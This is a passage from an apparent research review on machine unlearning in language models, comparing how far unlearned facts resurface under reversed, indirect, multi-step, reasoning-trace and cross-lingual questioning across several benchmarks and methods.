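Two smaller experiments suggest that some forgetting carries over to new question forms. Paul and colleagues wrote 50 open-ended questions about the computer science claims and found that GradDiff raised OLMo's average loss on the correct answers from 1.39 to 2.59. The model therefore assigned the correct answers lower probability even without options or blanks, but the paper gives no such figures for claims the model was meant to keep. They also took ten four-option questions and put the options in all 24 possible orders. The model answered 227 of the 240 versions correctly before unlearning and 114 (48%) afterwards, which is still well above the 25% expected by chance. Accuracy fell whichever letter the correct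 answer had, so unlearning had not simply made one letter less likely.

When Feng and colleagues retrained unlearned models, the amount of knowledge that returned also varied significantly with the format of the retraining data, even when the information in it was the same.

### Reversed and indirect questions

A question can also reverse a fact or avoid naming its subject. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called SUITE to test both changes. It contains 25 facts each about the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship.

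One of the facts is that the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The direct question is how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. The reversed question is which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The indirect question is how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred, so the model has to identify the disaster before it can answer.

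Peleg and colleagues had an AI model write 15 versions of each question, ten paraphrases and five with blanks to fill in. They used one AI model to write the training versions and another to write the test versions, so that an unlearned model couldn't pass by recognising a writing style. They counted an answer as leaked if any version of the question drew it out, and used another AI model to judge the responses.

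They first trained Llama-3.2-3B to forget the Challenger disaster using only direct questions, in imitation of an earlier benchmark. They then repeated this with SUITE's own training data, which adds reversed questions and a wider range of facts the model should keep. Neither training set included indirect questions. The table shows the percentage of the 25 facts that the model still revealed.

| Method | Training data | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reversed | Any question |
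|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| RMU | Direct only | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| RMU | SUITE | 8 | 68 | 96 | 100 |
| NPO | Direct only | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 |
| NPO | SUITE | 8 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| GradDiff | Direct only | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| GradDiff | SUITE | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

After unlearning with RMU, the model revealed 1 of 25 facts in response to direct questions, 20 in response to indirect questions, and all 25 in response to reversed questions. An evaluator who used only direct questions would have thought that RMU had almost succeeded.

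Peleg and colleagues asked the models trained on direct questions ten harmless questions that use the word "Challenger" but are not about the disaster, such as which company makes the car of that name. The RMU model produced gibberish for all ten. When they wrote "challenger" without the capital letter, it gave plausible answers, though often wrong ones. They concluded that the model had learned to react to one particular token. Such a filter would not block indirect questions, which never use the word.

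The results for reversed questions are harder to interpret because the answer to many of them is "Challenger", a name the model is supposed to keep. A model that had lost the figure of 73 seconds might still guess the best-known shuttle accident, and 15 versions of every question would give it many chances to do so. Peleg and colleagues had no reference model to show how often this happens, so the 100% may overstate how much knowledge RMU left in the model. Guessing is a weaker explanation for the results on indirect questions, because the model has to supply the missing detail.

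### What wider training data changed

With SUITE's training data, NPO's any-leak rate fell from 96% to 12%. Most of the improvement came on reversed questions, where the rate fell from 92% to 0%. That is not very surprising, since the training now included differently worded reversed questions about the same facts.

Indirect questions are a better test of whether forgetting spreads to a new form, because neither set of training data contained any. With only direct questions in training, indirect questions raised the leak rate by 12 percentage points for both NPO and GradDiff. With SUITE's data, the increase was 4 points for NPO and zero for GradDiff. Wider training therefore seems to have helped with a kind of question absent from training, but each fact counts for 4 points, so NPO's increase fell only from three extra leaked facts to one.

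Leakage also depended on how the training data was arranged. Peleg and colleagues paired each fact to be forgotten with a similarly worded one to be kept, so that the model had to tell them apart by content. When they dropped the pairing, GradDiff's any-leak rate rose from 4% to 40% and NPO's from 12% to 28%.

None of this helped RMU, whose any-leak rate stayed at 100%. Training it harder didn't solve the problem either. At the highest learning rate Peleg and colleagues tried, the model still revealed 76% of the facts, while its MMLU score had dropped from 58% to 23.5%, which is no better than guessing. They don't establish why RMU fails, but it may not suit short questions, since Li and colleagues developed it on longer material such as scientific papers.

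Peleg and colleagues' own method, JensUn++, was the most successful in the study and brought the any-leak rate on the Challenger disaster to 0%. It trains the model to say that it can't verify the information. In about half of the training examples, the model is given part of the true answer and has to switch to the refusal. When they removed the partial answers, the model leaked 48% of the facts in response to other questions, even though it had learned to refuse the training questions almost perfectly, with a training loss below one in a million.

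In a further test, Peleg and colleagues unlearned all four topics together in Llama and then retrained the model only on facts it was meant to keep. The any-leak rate rose from 38% to 62% with GradDiff and from 35% to 51% with NPO. Forgetting was much more stable with JensUn++, though its rate still rose from 8% to 11%.

### From nearby questions to distant contexts

If a switch to multiple choice can bring a fact back, a story, a program or another language probably can too. These contexts change the words around the fact and often the tokens of the answer, and both kinds of change weakened the forgetting in the studies above. A model trained to suppress "1947" after English sentences about Stephen King may still produce the same year written out in Hindi words.

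But models don't always reveal more in contexts that look more distant. Peleg and colleagues also tried ten unusual versions of each direct question, including French and Spanish translations, role-play, riddles and scrambled word order. After Llama had unlearned all four topics together through NPO with SUITE's training data, it revealed 2% of the facts in response to direct questions, 26% in response to reversed ones, and 8% in response to at least one of the unusual versions. The original model had revealed 71%, 91% and 64% respectively, so the low figure for the unusual versions isn't just because the model struggled to understand them. Across five methods and three models, adding these versions to the test never raised the overall leak rate by more than five percentage points.

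Whether a question names its subject may explain this. A French question about the Challenger disaster still contains the word "Challenger", as do the role-play and riddle that Peleg and colleagues give as examples, but an indirect question in plain English doesn't. If a model's forgetting depends on the name, the French question is closer to its training data than the indirect English one. This reassuring result may therefore not extend to languages that write the name in another script, such as Russian and Hindi, which Peleg and colleagues didn't test.

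Some nearby questions are also easier than distant ones. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, while writing a story requires the model to recall the fact unaided. A model could therefore leak more on multiple choice than in fiction even if its forgetting is no more thorough in fiction.

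## Can reasoning bring a forgotten fact back?

To answer SUITE's indirect questions, a model first had to work out which event they meant. Many other questions depend on a fact without asking for it. Suppose a model has unlearned that a man called Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and can no longer give his citizenship correctly when asked. Someone then asks which continent his country of citizenship is in. The model has to get from Louis Joseph to France and from France to Europe, and unlearning should have blocked only the first step. If it answers "Europe", it may have used the forgotten fact without writing it down, or it may have guessed, since there are only a few continents and the name sounds French.

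Reasoning can also lead to the forgotten fact itself. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* gives the example of a model that has unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Such a model could work out the answer even if its weights held no trace of the original fact. A right answer about Mount Fuji is therefore weaker evidence of leftover memory than a right answer about Louis Joseph, provided the model couldn't guess the continent.

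### Six kinds of reasoning

The Louis Joseph question comes from *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether forgotten facts stay forgotten under six kinds of reasoning. The facts came from MQuAKE, a dataset based on Wikidata, and from the Harry Potter books. GPT-4o combined them into questions that didn't state the forgotten fact. Other AI models then checked that each question broke down into the intended facts and had only one answer. The MQuAKE part has 500 questions for each kind of reasoning.

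The researchers applied six unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, including gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and the task-vector method. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to overlearn the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change from the original model's weights. The researchers measured forget quality, the share of the original accuracy that unlearning removes. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 60% to 24% has a forget quality of 1 − 24/60, or 60%. The table gives the forget quality of four of the methods on Llama.

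| Kind of question | What the model has to do | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Recall one fact | 72.0 | 71.9 | 59.0 | 22.0 |
| Chain | Follow one fact to the next | 82.8 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 33.0 |
| Rule | Apply a general rule to a case | 76.7 | 63.0 | 52.7 | 6.8 |
| Alias | Use another name for the same thing | 69.1 | 59.9 | 39.8 | 81.6 |
| Shared property | Find what two things have in common | 74.7 | 44.3 | 69.4 | 87.9 |
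| Elimination | Rule out the alternatives | 33.3 | 31.4 | 34.9 | 81.3 |
| Negated consequence | Reason back from something that is not so | 88.6 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 10.6 |

The task-vector method scored 63.5 on chained questions and 27.6 on questions that reason back from a negated consequence. Earlier benchmarks mostly used chained questions, so the method would have looked much more thorough on them than it does here. Chained questions didn't consistently recover more forgotten knowledge than direct questions did. Forget quality was lower on chained questions in ten of the 18 combinations of model and method, and higher in the other eight.

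Some of the low scores may have little to do with memory. One of the Harry Potter examples asks what follows if every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and a certain person will not learn it. The answer, that this person is not a student of Dumbledore, follows from the question alone, so a model that had never seen the books could get it right. An elimination question has a similar weakness if it names the candidates and rules out all but one. Forget quality doesn't correct for this, because it compares the unlearned model only with the original, not with a reference model.

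Some scores were negative, which means accuracy rose after unlearning. Attention shifting, which weakens the model's attention to important words in the forget set, scored −54.8 on rule questions with Llama. Unlearning can't have taught the model new facts, so the gain must have another cause, perhaps a change in how the model phrases its answers. Qian and colleagues report accuracy before unlearning only as an average over all six kinds of question, so it is unclear how many answers account for the gain.

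They also tried to bring back answers the models had lost. When they let the task-vector version of Llama answer each question five times and accepted any correct answer, it recovered 32.6% of the direct answers and 44.0% of the multi-step ones. Multi-step answers were easier to recover in most of their tests. But five attempts also make a lucky guess more likely, especially on questions with few plausible answers, such as the one about continents.

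### Facts that point to the missing one

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* examines which related facts a model retains after unlearning one. The researchers chose 200 facts for each of two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, from YAGO3-10, a large database built partly from Wikipedia. After unlearning a fact, they asked the model about related ones, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the possible answers. They kept the facts it confirmed with enough confidence and followed chains of up to three. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated, from 0 to 5, how confidently the unlearned fact could be inferred from the remaining ones.

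The researchers measured confidence by entropy, which is 0 when the model is certain of its choice, 1 when it is split evenly between two choices, and about 1.58 when it is split evenly between all three. They discarded any fact with an entropy above 1. In one case, they made a model unlearn that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The fact's entropy rose from 0.252 to 1.127, so the model seemed to have forgotten it. But the model still confirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties (0.512) and that this company owns Brookfield Place (0.441). From these two facts, o4-mini could infer the missing one. The inference is a good guess but not certain, since a company can own buildings by many architects.

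Their effectiveness score is the average relative fall in the judge's rating, so it has the same form as forget quality. Taking the supporting facts into account lowered the score by at least 20% in most settings, and by more than 30% in over half. With NPO on Qwen, for example, it fell from 0.389 to 0.244. Some of the largest relative drops mean less because they come from methods that had caused almost no forgetting to begin with. One such score fell by 74%, from 0.027 to 0.007.

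This test is also stricter than requiring the unlearned model to match the reference model. A model trained without any statement of who created Brookfield Place could still know the two supporting facts, and the judge could make the same inference from them. Because o4-mini does the reasoning, the score measures what a capable outsider could infer from the unlearned model's answers, and the model may never make the connection itself.

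*GONE*, a benchmark from Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), does require the unlearned model to connect the facts itself. They trained models to forget Wikidata facts using only direct questions, then tested them on questions that combine two or three facts, scoring each answer by its word overlap with the correct one. Applying the forget-quality formula to their figures adjusts for how well each model did before unlearning.

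| Model and method | Overlap removed, direct questions | Overlap removed, multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent | 17% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 61% | 33% |
| Mistral-7B, gradient ascent | 98% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B, NPO | 99% | Over 99% |

Forgetting carried over only partly in three of these cases, but almost completely with NPO on Mistral. That model's answers about retained facts overlapped slightly more with the correct ones than before unlearning, so it hadn't simply broken down. Correcting for the starting level matters most for Mistral, which was already weak on multi-step questions, with an overlap of 0.42 before unlearning against 0.89 for Llama. On the benchmark's own scale, where 1 means no overlap, Mistral scored 0.78 on these questions after gradient ascent, but it had scored 0.58 before any unlearning.

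Dahal and colleagues also propose a method, NEDS, which combines NPO with ordinary training on ten related facts for each fact to be forgotten. NEDS left almost no overlap on multi-step questions in either model, and Llama's overlap on retained facts fell only from 0.73 to 0.70. This is good evidence that training on direct questions can be enough to stop a model from answering multi-step questions too. The overlap on multi-step questions may be too low, though, because even a reference model would match some of the words.

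### Are well-connected facts more likely to leak?

If related knowledge helps bring a fact back, a fact with many links should leak more than an isolated one. Shah, Hu and Le (2025) tested this in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* with 300 questions about Harry Potter and 300 about US senators, each in four wordings. They built a network for each subject by linking names that occur together in the books or in Wikipedia articles. They gave every question an entanglement score based on how many times it mentions each name. Each name's count is multiplied by 0.85 for every link between that name and the nearest central figure, and the results are added up.

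Before unlearning, models were more likely to answer high-scoring questions correctly, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After unlearning with the method from *Who's Harry Potter?*, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other output, they became negative, at −0.14 to −0.25. This reversal appeared in both subjects and in all four models, which had 2.7 to 13 billion weights.

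Shah and colleagues suggest that a well-connected fact shares weights with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly. They think the *Who's Harry Potter?* method covers the answers with generic ones and leaves the links intact, but they didn't examine the weights to confirm this. The reversed effect is also small, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall.

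To test whether entanglement causes the difference, the researchers rewrote questions to raise or lower the entanglement score without changing what was asked. For example, they replaced "the legislation" with the name of the bill. Raising the score increased the share of correct answers from 11% to 69% in models unlearned with the *Who's Harry Potter?* method, but reduced it from 13% to 4% in models unlearned with gradient ascent. Lowering the score reduced the share from 74% to 12% with *Who's Harry Potter?* and increased it from 37% to 62% with gradient ascent.

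Naming a bill also gives the model a clue, which could explain the increase to 69%. It can't explain why similar clues lowered recall after gradient ascent, so the opposite effects probably reflect a real difference between the methods. But the score measures a question's wording, and its links show only which names occur together, so the study is better evidence about association than about logical reasoning.

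### Leaks in the written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they give a final answer, so a fact can appear in the reasoning even if the answer leaves it out. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) used the unlearning method RMU to remove the hazardous knowledge covered by the WMDP benchmark from two such models. They had OpenAI's o3-mini sort the written reasoning into four levels: irrelevant to the question, adding relevant knowledge, correctly ruling out a wrong option, and pointing to the right answer. They counted all but the first level as leaks.

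| Model | Measure | Before | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Correct final answers | 61.8% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning that leaks | 72.5% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Correct final answers | 75.7% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Reasoning that leaks | 86.5% | 31.2% |

RMU removed 84% of the smaller model's accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, and 89% of the larger model's. It reduced the share of reasoning that leaked by 73% in the smaller model and 64% in the larger one, leaving 20% and 31%. More of the knowledge therefore remained in the reasoning than in the answers. These remaining shares may overstate how much hazardous knowledge survived, because a model that had never learned the material could still mention some relevant general biology.

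The gap is much wider when unlearning targets only the final answer. *R-TOFU*, by Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), adds written reasoning to TOFU's questions about invented authors. In one experiment, they trained a model to end with "I don't know" but left the reasoning out of the training signal. On a scale where 1 means complete forgetting, the final answers scored 0.92 and the reasoning 0.08. The low reasoning score is unsurprising because the training did nothing to discourage the model from writing the facts there, but a test of the final answers alone would have missed the leak.

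Li, Chen and Ding (2026), in *CiPO*, found that the starting model provided by *R-TOFU* solved none of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, although the model it was built from had solved 62%. They trained a better replacement and repeated the experiment. The final answers scored 0.93 and the reasoning scored 0.25 (up from 0.06 before unlearning), so the gap between answers and reasoning remained.

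They found a similar gap with questions about real people. The same kind of training cut correct final answers from 80% to 5%, but an AI judge's leak score for the reasoning fell only from 0.79 to 0.64. The unlearning was hardly successful, though, because the model had mostly learned to refuse. Its correct answers to questions it should still have answered also fell, from 79% to 10%.

Unlearning the reasoning as well can leave a model unable to reason about the subject at all. Wang and colleagues extended RMU to scramble the internal states behind the reasoning, and reported that leaks fell to 1% in one model and zero in the other, with little loss in mathematics. But their scale counts irrelevant text as a success, so gibberish would pass. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) tested this method on *R-TOFU* and found that 95% to 100% of the responses to questions about the material to be forgotten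 were incoherent, and many never reached an answer. The two studies used different questions, so this doesn't prove that the earlier result came from gibberish, but it makes that result harder to trust.

The same paper proposes REDaCT, a method designed to suppress knowledge while leaving the model's weights unchanged. A separate classifier looks for the first sentence that leaks, and the model then continues from just before that sentence, with an added input that steers it towards a refusal. In the paper's tests, none of the final answers leaked, and very little of the reasoning did.

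### Remembering or working it out

Researchers disagree about whether unlearning has failed if a model can work out a forgotten fact again. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2025) argue for "deep unlearning", in which nobody can deduce the target fact from those the model keeps. For example, to forget that Anna is Ben's grandmother, a model would also have to forget either that Anna is Carl's mother or that Carl is Ben's father. Their benchmark, as Qian and colleagues describe it, has 700 facts about 100 invented people and 48 logical rules that connect them. It measures whether the target can still be deduced and how much other knowledge the unlearning method destroys.

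In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) instead conclude that developers who want to control what a model produces also need to filter its content. Even after exact unlearning, a user can put the missing information back into the prompt, and a capable model can then reason with it as if it had never forgotten. On this view, removing more supporting facts can't solve the problem, because the user can supply those too.

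A deduced answer doesn't count as a failure when judged against the reference model, since that model could deduce it too. This standard may satisfy someone who only wants their data taken out of the training set, but not a developer who wants to keep hazardous knowledge from users, because a deduced answer is as harmful as a remembered one. In both cases, it matters whether the model remembered or deduced the fact, because a remembered fact calls for a better unlearning method, while a deduced one calls for removing more facts or filtering the output.

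The most direct way to tell them apart is to put the same questions to a reference model. If it answers just as many correctly, the unlearned model's answers are no evidence of leftover memory. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a reference model for TOFU often gave correct answers about authors absent from its training data, including some answers that seemed hard to guess. The paper suggests this happened because the forgotten and retained authors resemble each other. Researchers can't make this comparison for the real-world facts in MQuAKE, YAGO3-10 or *GONE*, which have no reference model.

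Experimenters can also check whether the model has anything to reason from. If it knows none of the supporting facts and still answers correctly more often than it would by guessing, memory is the more likely explanation. Invented people are useful for this test because the experimenters know every fact and rule that could lead to the answer. With real facts, the procedure in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* can list many of the supporting facts, but only those in its database and within three steps.

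Experimenters could also remove the supporting facts. If the answer then disappears, the model was probably deducing it from them. This is hard to do cleanly, because unlearning the supporting facts may also damage the original fact, especially if they share weights, as Shah and colleagues suspect.

Researchers can also stop a reasoning model from writing out its steps, as Yoon and colleagues did by giving it an empty reasoning section to continue from. They had trained one model to say "I don't know" in both its reasoning and its answer, and after four passes through the training data it seemed to have forgotten everything. When it had to skip the reasoning, its answers again overlapped heavily with the forgotten ones. It can't have derived them in writing, which suggests that the training had only suppressed the memory. But some of the overlap isn't evidence of memory, since the same model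 scored 0.40 before it had learned any of the facts and 0.74 afterwards. The model could also have deduced some answers, because models can infer some facts from scattered training examples without writing any steps.

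## Does forgotten knowledge resurface in other languages and in translation?

Answering a Hindi question about a fact that a model unlearned in English takes no extra reasoning, but almost every token in the question is new. If the model replies in Hindi, the tokens of the answer are new too, which matters a great deal. Translating a passage about the forgotten subject is a different task because the passage supplies the facts.

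*Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two early studies from 2024. Choi, Min and Choo made multilingual models unlearn general knowledge using only English text, but the models still revealed it when questioned in other languages. Lu and Koehn planted false information in a model in one language and found that it spread to others, and that unlearning in English alone was not enough to remove it from those languages. Both studies recommended unlearning in several languages at once.

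### One language against 173 others

Skow and colleagues ran by far the largest of these tests. They taught facts about TOFU's invented authors to three small models, Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, training a separate copy of each model in each of 27 languages. They then made each of the 81 copies unlearn a tenth of the authors in the language it was trained in, using three methods separately, which produced 243 unlearned models. Another 44 came from copies of Tiny Aya that had learned the facts in three languages, for a total of 287. The benchmark covers 174 combinations of language and script, 101 of which have little text available for training.

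The table gives their results for models that learned the facts in one language. All figures are percentages. The first three rows show how much of the original access each method removed.

| Measure | SimNPO | GradDiff | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed in the trained language | 97.2 | 99.7 | 100.2 |
| Removed with only the question in another language | 91.0 | 96.4 | 91.1 |
| Removed with question and answer in another language | 81.8 | 110.5 | 63.5 |
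| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0 | 71.1 | 18.0 |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2 | 26.2 | 75.4 |

Asking in another language brought back little of the unlearned knowledge as long as the answer stayed in the trained language. When the answer changed language too, SimNPO left 18% of the access to that knowledge and RMU left more than a third. Testing RMU only in the trained language would have shown complete forgetting, but RMU removed at least 90% of the access in only 18% of the other languages and left three quarters of it in the worst one.

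GradDiff looks best, but overshooting the reference level inflates its average, and it fell short of 90% removal in 29% of the other languages. According to the paper's text, fewer than 20% of the alternative routes reached the trained route's level of removal. That fits RMU's figure in the table but not the other two methods' figures.

The unlearned facts sometimes remained most accessible in a widely spoken language. After RMU, they were most accessible in Russian in 27 of 70 models and in English in ten. After SimNPO, no language stood out, and the most frequent, Kannada, ranked first in only five models. These results exclude languages in which a model could hardly use the facts before unlearning, on average nearly half of the languages.

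Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tried a less natural combination, asking in one of ten languages and telling the model to answer in another. On average, the answers' word overlap with the correct ones fell from 0.066 to 0.024. The overlap also fell for facts the model was meant to keep, so part of the drop came from the difficulty of switching languages. This makes a test that forces a switch easier for an unlearned model to pass than one that asks and answers in the same language. A few pairs went against the trend, such as Arabic questions with Thai answers.

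### The same language in another script

Changing the script can matter as much as changing the language. Skow and colleagues made models unlearn facts using Hindi questions in Latin letters, while the answers stayed in Hindi's own script, Devanagari. One question was about the genre that an invented author, Kalkidan Abera, mainly writes in. Unlearning lowered the likelihood of the correct answer from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Devanagari.

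That is a single question, but the effect was also large on average. Across 16 training runs with SimNPO and RMU, unlearning lowered the likelihood of correct answers more when the test used the same script as the training. The average difference in log-likelihood was 6.05 for SimNPO and 8.26 for RMU, or factors of about 420 and 3,900 if the logarithms are natural, as is usual.

This is hard to reconcile with the table above, where changing only the question's language restored at most 9% of the access. One difference is that those models had unlearned each fact in the form they had learned it in. The high starting likelihood in Devanagari suggests that this model had learned the fact in Devanagari and then unlearned it in Latin letters. But this mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because forgetting also carried over poorly in the opposite direction. Another difference is that the Hindi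 runs stopped after a fixed 100 updates, whereas the other models trained until they had forgotten a set amount.

The author's name may also matter. The Devanagari question has the name in Devanagari too, so a model that had learned to react to "Kalkidan Abera" in Latin letters would not react to it. Peleg and colleagues' RMU model depended on a name in this way. Some multilingual tests can't expose such a dependence because they leave names unchanged. Hwang and colleagues, for instance, kept people's names in English even in Chinese and Russian questions, so that the model would link them to the same people.

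### Facts learned in several languages

A model that has learned a fact only in Spanish can answer in Thai only because of the Spanish training. Forgetting spreads much less between the two languages if the model has learned the fact in both. In a further experiment, Skow and colleagues taught models the same facts in six languages and then used SimNPO to unlearn them in one. On average, the models kept between 72% and 88% of their access to the facts in the other five, depending on the model and the set of languages. For facts learned in one language, the figure was 18%. The two experiments covered different languages, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large.

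In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with Aya-Expanse-8B. They taught it about TOFU's authors in ten languages, then made it unlearn two of the authors in one language at a time. With NPO and two versions of GradDiff, forgetting stayed mostly in the language used for unlearning. After unlearning in English, for example, the model named the wrong award when asked in English which prize one author had won, but still gave the correct one, the Prix Goncourt, when asked in French. After unlearning in French, it failed in both languages, and its French answer just repeated pieces of the author's name.

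The effect of unlearning on other languages varies a lot. In one test by Farashah and colleagues, unlearning in English reduced the probability of correct answers in Russian to 38% of its earlier value, and unlearning in Russian reduced it in English to 20%. These effects are substantial, but the researchers picked them out to show that transfer depends on direction. Their ratios also don't subtract what a reference model would score, so less of the knowledge remains than the ratios suggest.

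Shao and colleagues found an even bigger difference between directions. After unlearning with GradDiff in Bengali, answers in English still had a word overlap of 0.519 with the correct ones, while after unlearning in English, the overlap in Bengali was 0.009. An evaluator therefore can't infer how well forgetting carries from Bengali to English by testing it from English to Bengali.

Forgetting spreads slightly more between languages with similar grammar. Farashah and colleagues compared their results with three measures of the distance between languages, and differences in syntax best predicted how much knowledge remained. But the correlations were 0.35 to 0.40, so syntax accounts for at most 16% of the variation. Similarity in how the languages sound predicted even less. Farashah and colleagues also found no sign that forgetting spreads mainly through languages with a lot of training text,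 which Lu and Koehn had thought important.

In the study by Shao and colleagues, forgetting spread much further. They taught Llama-3.1-8B about events that took place after its release, such as Hurricane Helene, in ten languages. They then tested six methods of making it unlearn some of these events in one language. They describe the forgetting as incomplete because word overlap was higher in the other languages than in the language used for unlearning. But compared with their reference model, which never learned the facts, the forgetting in the other languages was on average more than complete. The reference model had an overlap of 0.208, while the six methods' averages in those languages ranged from 0.044 to 0.164.

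Much of the forgetting in other languages was damage to knowledge the model should have kept, though. Each event to forget was paired with a similar one to keep, such as Hurricane Helene with Hurricane Milton. After unlearning with SimNPO, overlap on the events to keep was 0.779 in the trained language, slightly higher than before, but in the other languages it fell from 0.763 to 0.433. Unlearning was therefore much less selective outside the trained language. Forgetting may also have spread so far because the forget set was as large as the retain set, whereas Farashah and colleagues removed only 1% of their data.

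Shao and colleagues also tried to make the model forget facts in one language while keeping them in the other nine, but none of the six methods succeeded. In the languages that should have kept the facts, average overlap was 0.807 before unlearning and 0.179 after the best method. This kind of damage can easily go unnoticed in a general test. In the same experiment, gradient ascent lowered the score on Belebele, a multilingual reading test, only from 0.809 to 0.787, but in the trained language it lowered overlap on the facts the model should have kept from 0.827 to 0.078.

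### Choosing which languages to unlearn in

The obvious remedy is to unlearn in every language. Skow and colleagues tried this on nine models that had each learned facts in six languages, and had the models write out their answers. After unlearning in English alone, 55% of the answers disclosed the forgotten facts in full. After unlearning in all six languages, only 14% did, but the share of gibberish rose from 3% to 17%. Unlearning in the best three languages came close, with 20% full disclosure and 13% gibberish. Using all six languages damaged knowledge of other facts more than using the best three, but almost the same amount as using English alone. Skow and colleagues' warning that using all the languages does more damage therefore holds only in comparison with the best three.

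There are 20 ways to choose three languages for unlearning from English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili. The worst choice left about twice as much access to the unlearned knowledge in the other three languages as the best.

Picking the three languages that work best individually isn't reliable. In another set, English was the best single language for both Aya and Qwen, and Japanese was the worst. But the best trio in the same run was Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, and the worst was English, Spanish and Chinese.

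Skow and colleagues designed COVER, a method for selecting languages that doesn't require translating the material the model is meant to forget. It uses harmless examples in all the candidate languages and compares the model's internal states. If the model treats two languages alike, its state for a sentence in one should be closer to its state for that sentence's translation than to that for any other sentence in the second language. COVER measures this margin for each pair of languages. It then uses a scoring rule, fitted to the results of earlier unlearning runs, to look for three languages such that each remaining language closely matches at least one of them.

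On two new forget sets, COVER left less access in the remaining languages than an average choice of three languages did. The reduction was about 27% for Aya, 13% for Qwen, and 8% and 15% for Llama. Llama's 8% is uncertain because the reduction varied across training runs by more than its own average. Even the largest reduction only lowered the remaining access from 39% to about 29%. For Aya and Qwen, COVER chose the same languages as a simpler version without the fitted rule, so the margins alone account for those gains.

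The gains were smaller on real news articles with human translations in eight languages. COVER reduced remaining access by 6.1% for Aya and 2.6% for Qwen when the prompt started at the beginning of an article, and by 2.0% and 0.9% when it started in the middle.

In *μ²-Bench*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found no support for a simpler rule, such as choosing languages by script or by the amount of text available. They taught Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B about invented people in four languages, unlearned some of those people in the same four, and tested the models in four others. The training languages were English, German, Indonesian and Afrikaans in one set-up, and Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai in the other. Forgetting sometimes carried over better to one script, or to languages with more text, but no pattern held across both models and both set-ups.

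The models differed more clearly. In the first set-up, before unlearning, Gemma correctly answered 77% of the questions about the people to be forgotten in languages in which it had never been taught the answers, and Qwen answered 43%. After 1% of the people were unlearned with NPO, Gemma still answered 67.5% and Qwen about 26%. Gemma had also forgotten little in the trained languages, where it still got 83% right.

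The same study included LingTea, a method that Choi and colleagues designed for multilingual unlearning. It came first in 69% of the comparisons in the trained languages and 86% of those in the untrained languages. But a method could come first and still cause very little forgetting. In the Gemma example above, LingTea left 73% of the answers correct in the untrained languages, which was worse than NPO.

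### Answers in the wrong language

Unlearning can also make a model switch languages without being asked. Hwang and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen2-7B about 40 invented people in five languages, then made it unlearn some of them in English only. Afterwards, it answered nearly every question in Chinese. Many tests compare an answer's wording with the expected answer, so they can miss a correct answer in Chinese when the expected one is in English. The researchers therefore also had ChatGPT judge whether each answer contained the right information, whatever its language.

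| Language of the question | Word overlap with the expected answer | Share correct according to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| English | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| German | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Korean | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Russian | 0.00 | 0.36 |

Text matching gave the model a perfect score for forgetting in four of the five languages, although the model still answered correctly half the time on average. Text matching was just as misleading for facts the model was meant to keep. Word overlap in those four languages was between 0.00 and 0.03, but ChatGPT judged 90% to 94% of the answers correct.

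The evidence for the language switch is strong, but the 50% figure is only a rough estimate of how much knowledge remained. All of ChatGPT's scores for the forgotten facts are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests there were only 14 questions in each language. Some were also easy to guess, since the invented people had two possible genders, three religions and three levels of education. Random guessing would get about 20% of the questions right.

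Hwang and colleagues think the switch happens because the training penalises only English words. A model with closely linked languages can avoid the penalty by using the equivalent Chinese word. Two of their results fit this explanation. First, Llama-3.1-8B switched to Spanish when asked in English, and in both models the new language was the one whose internal states most resembled those for English. Second, Llama 2, which is weaker in other languages, hardly switched. It is less clear how the explanation accounts for Qwen2's Chinese answers to German and Korean questions, because the training had not penalised words in those languages.

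Unlearning in all five languages almost eliminated the problem, as did originally teaching Qwen2 the facts only in English. But a developer may not know which languages a model learned something in, and so can't be sure which ones to use for unlearning.

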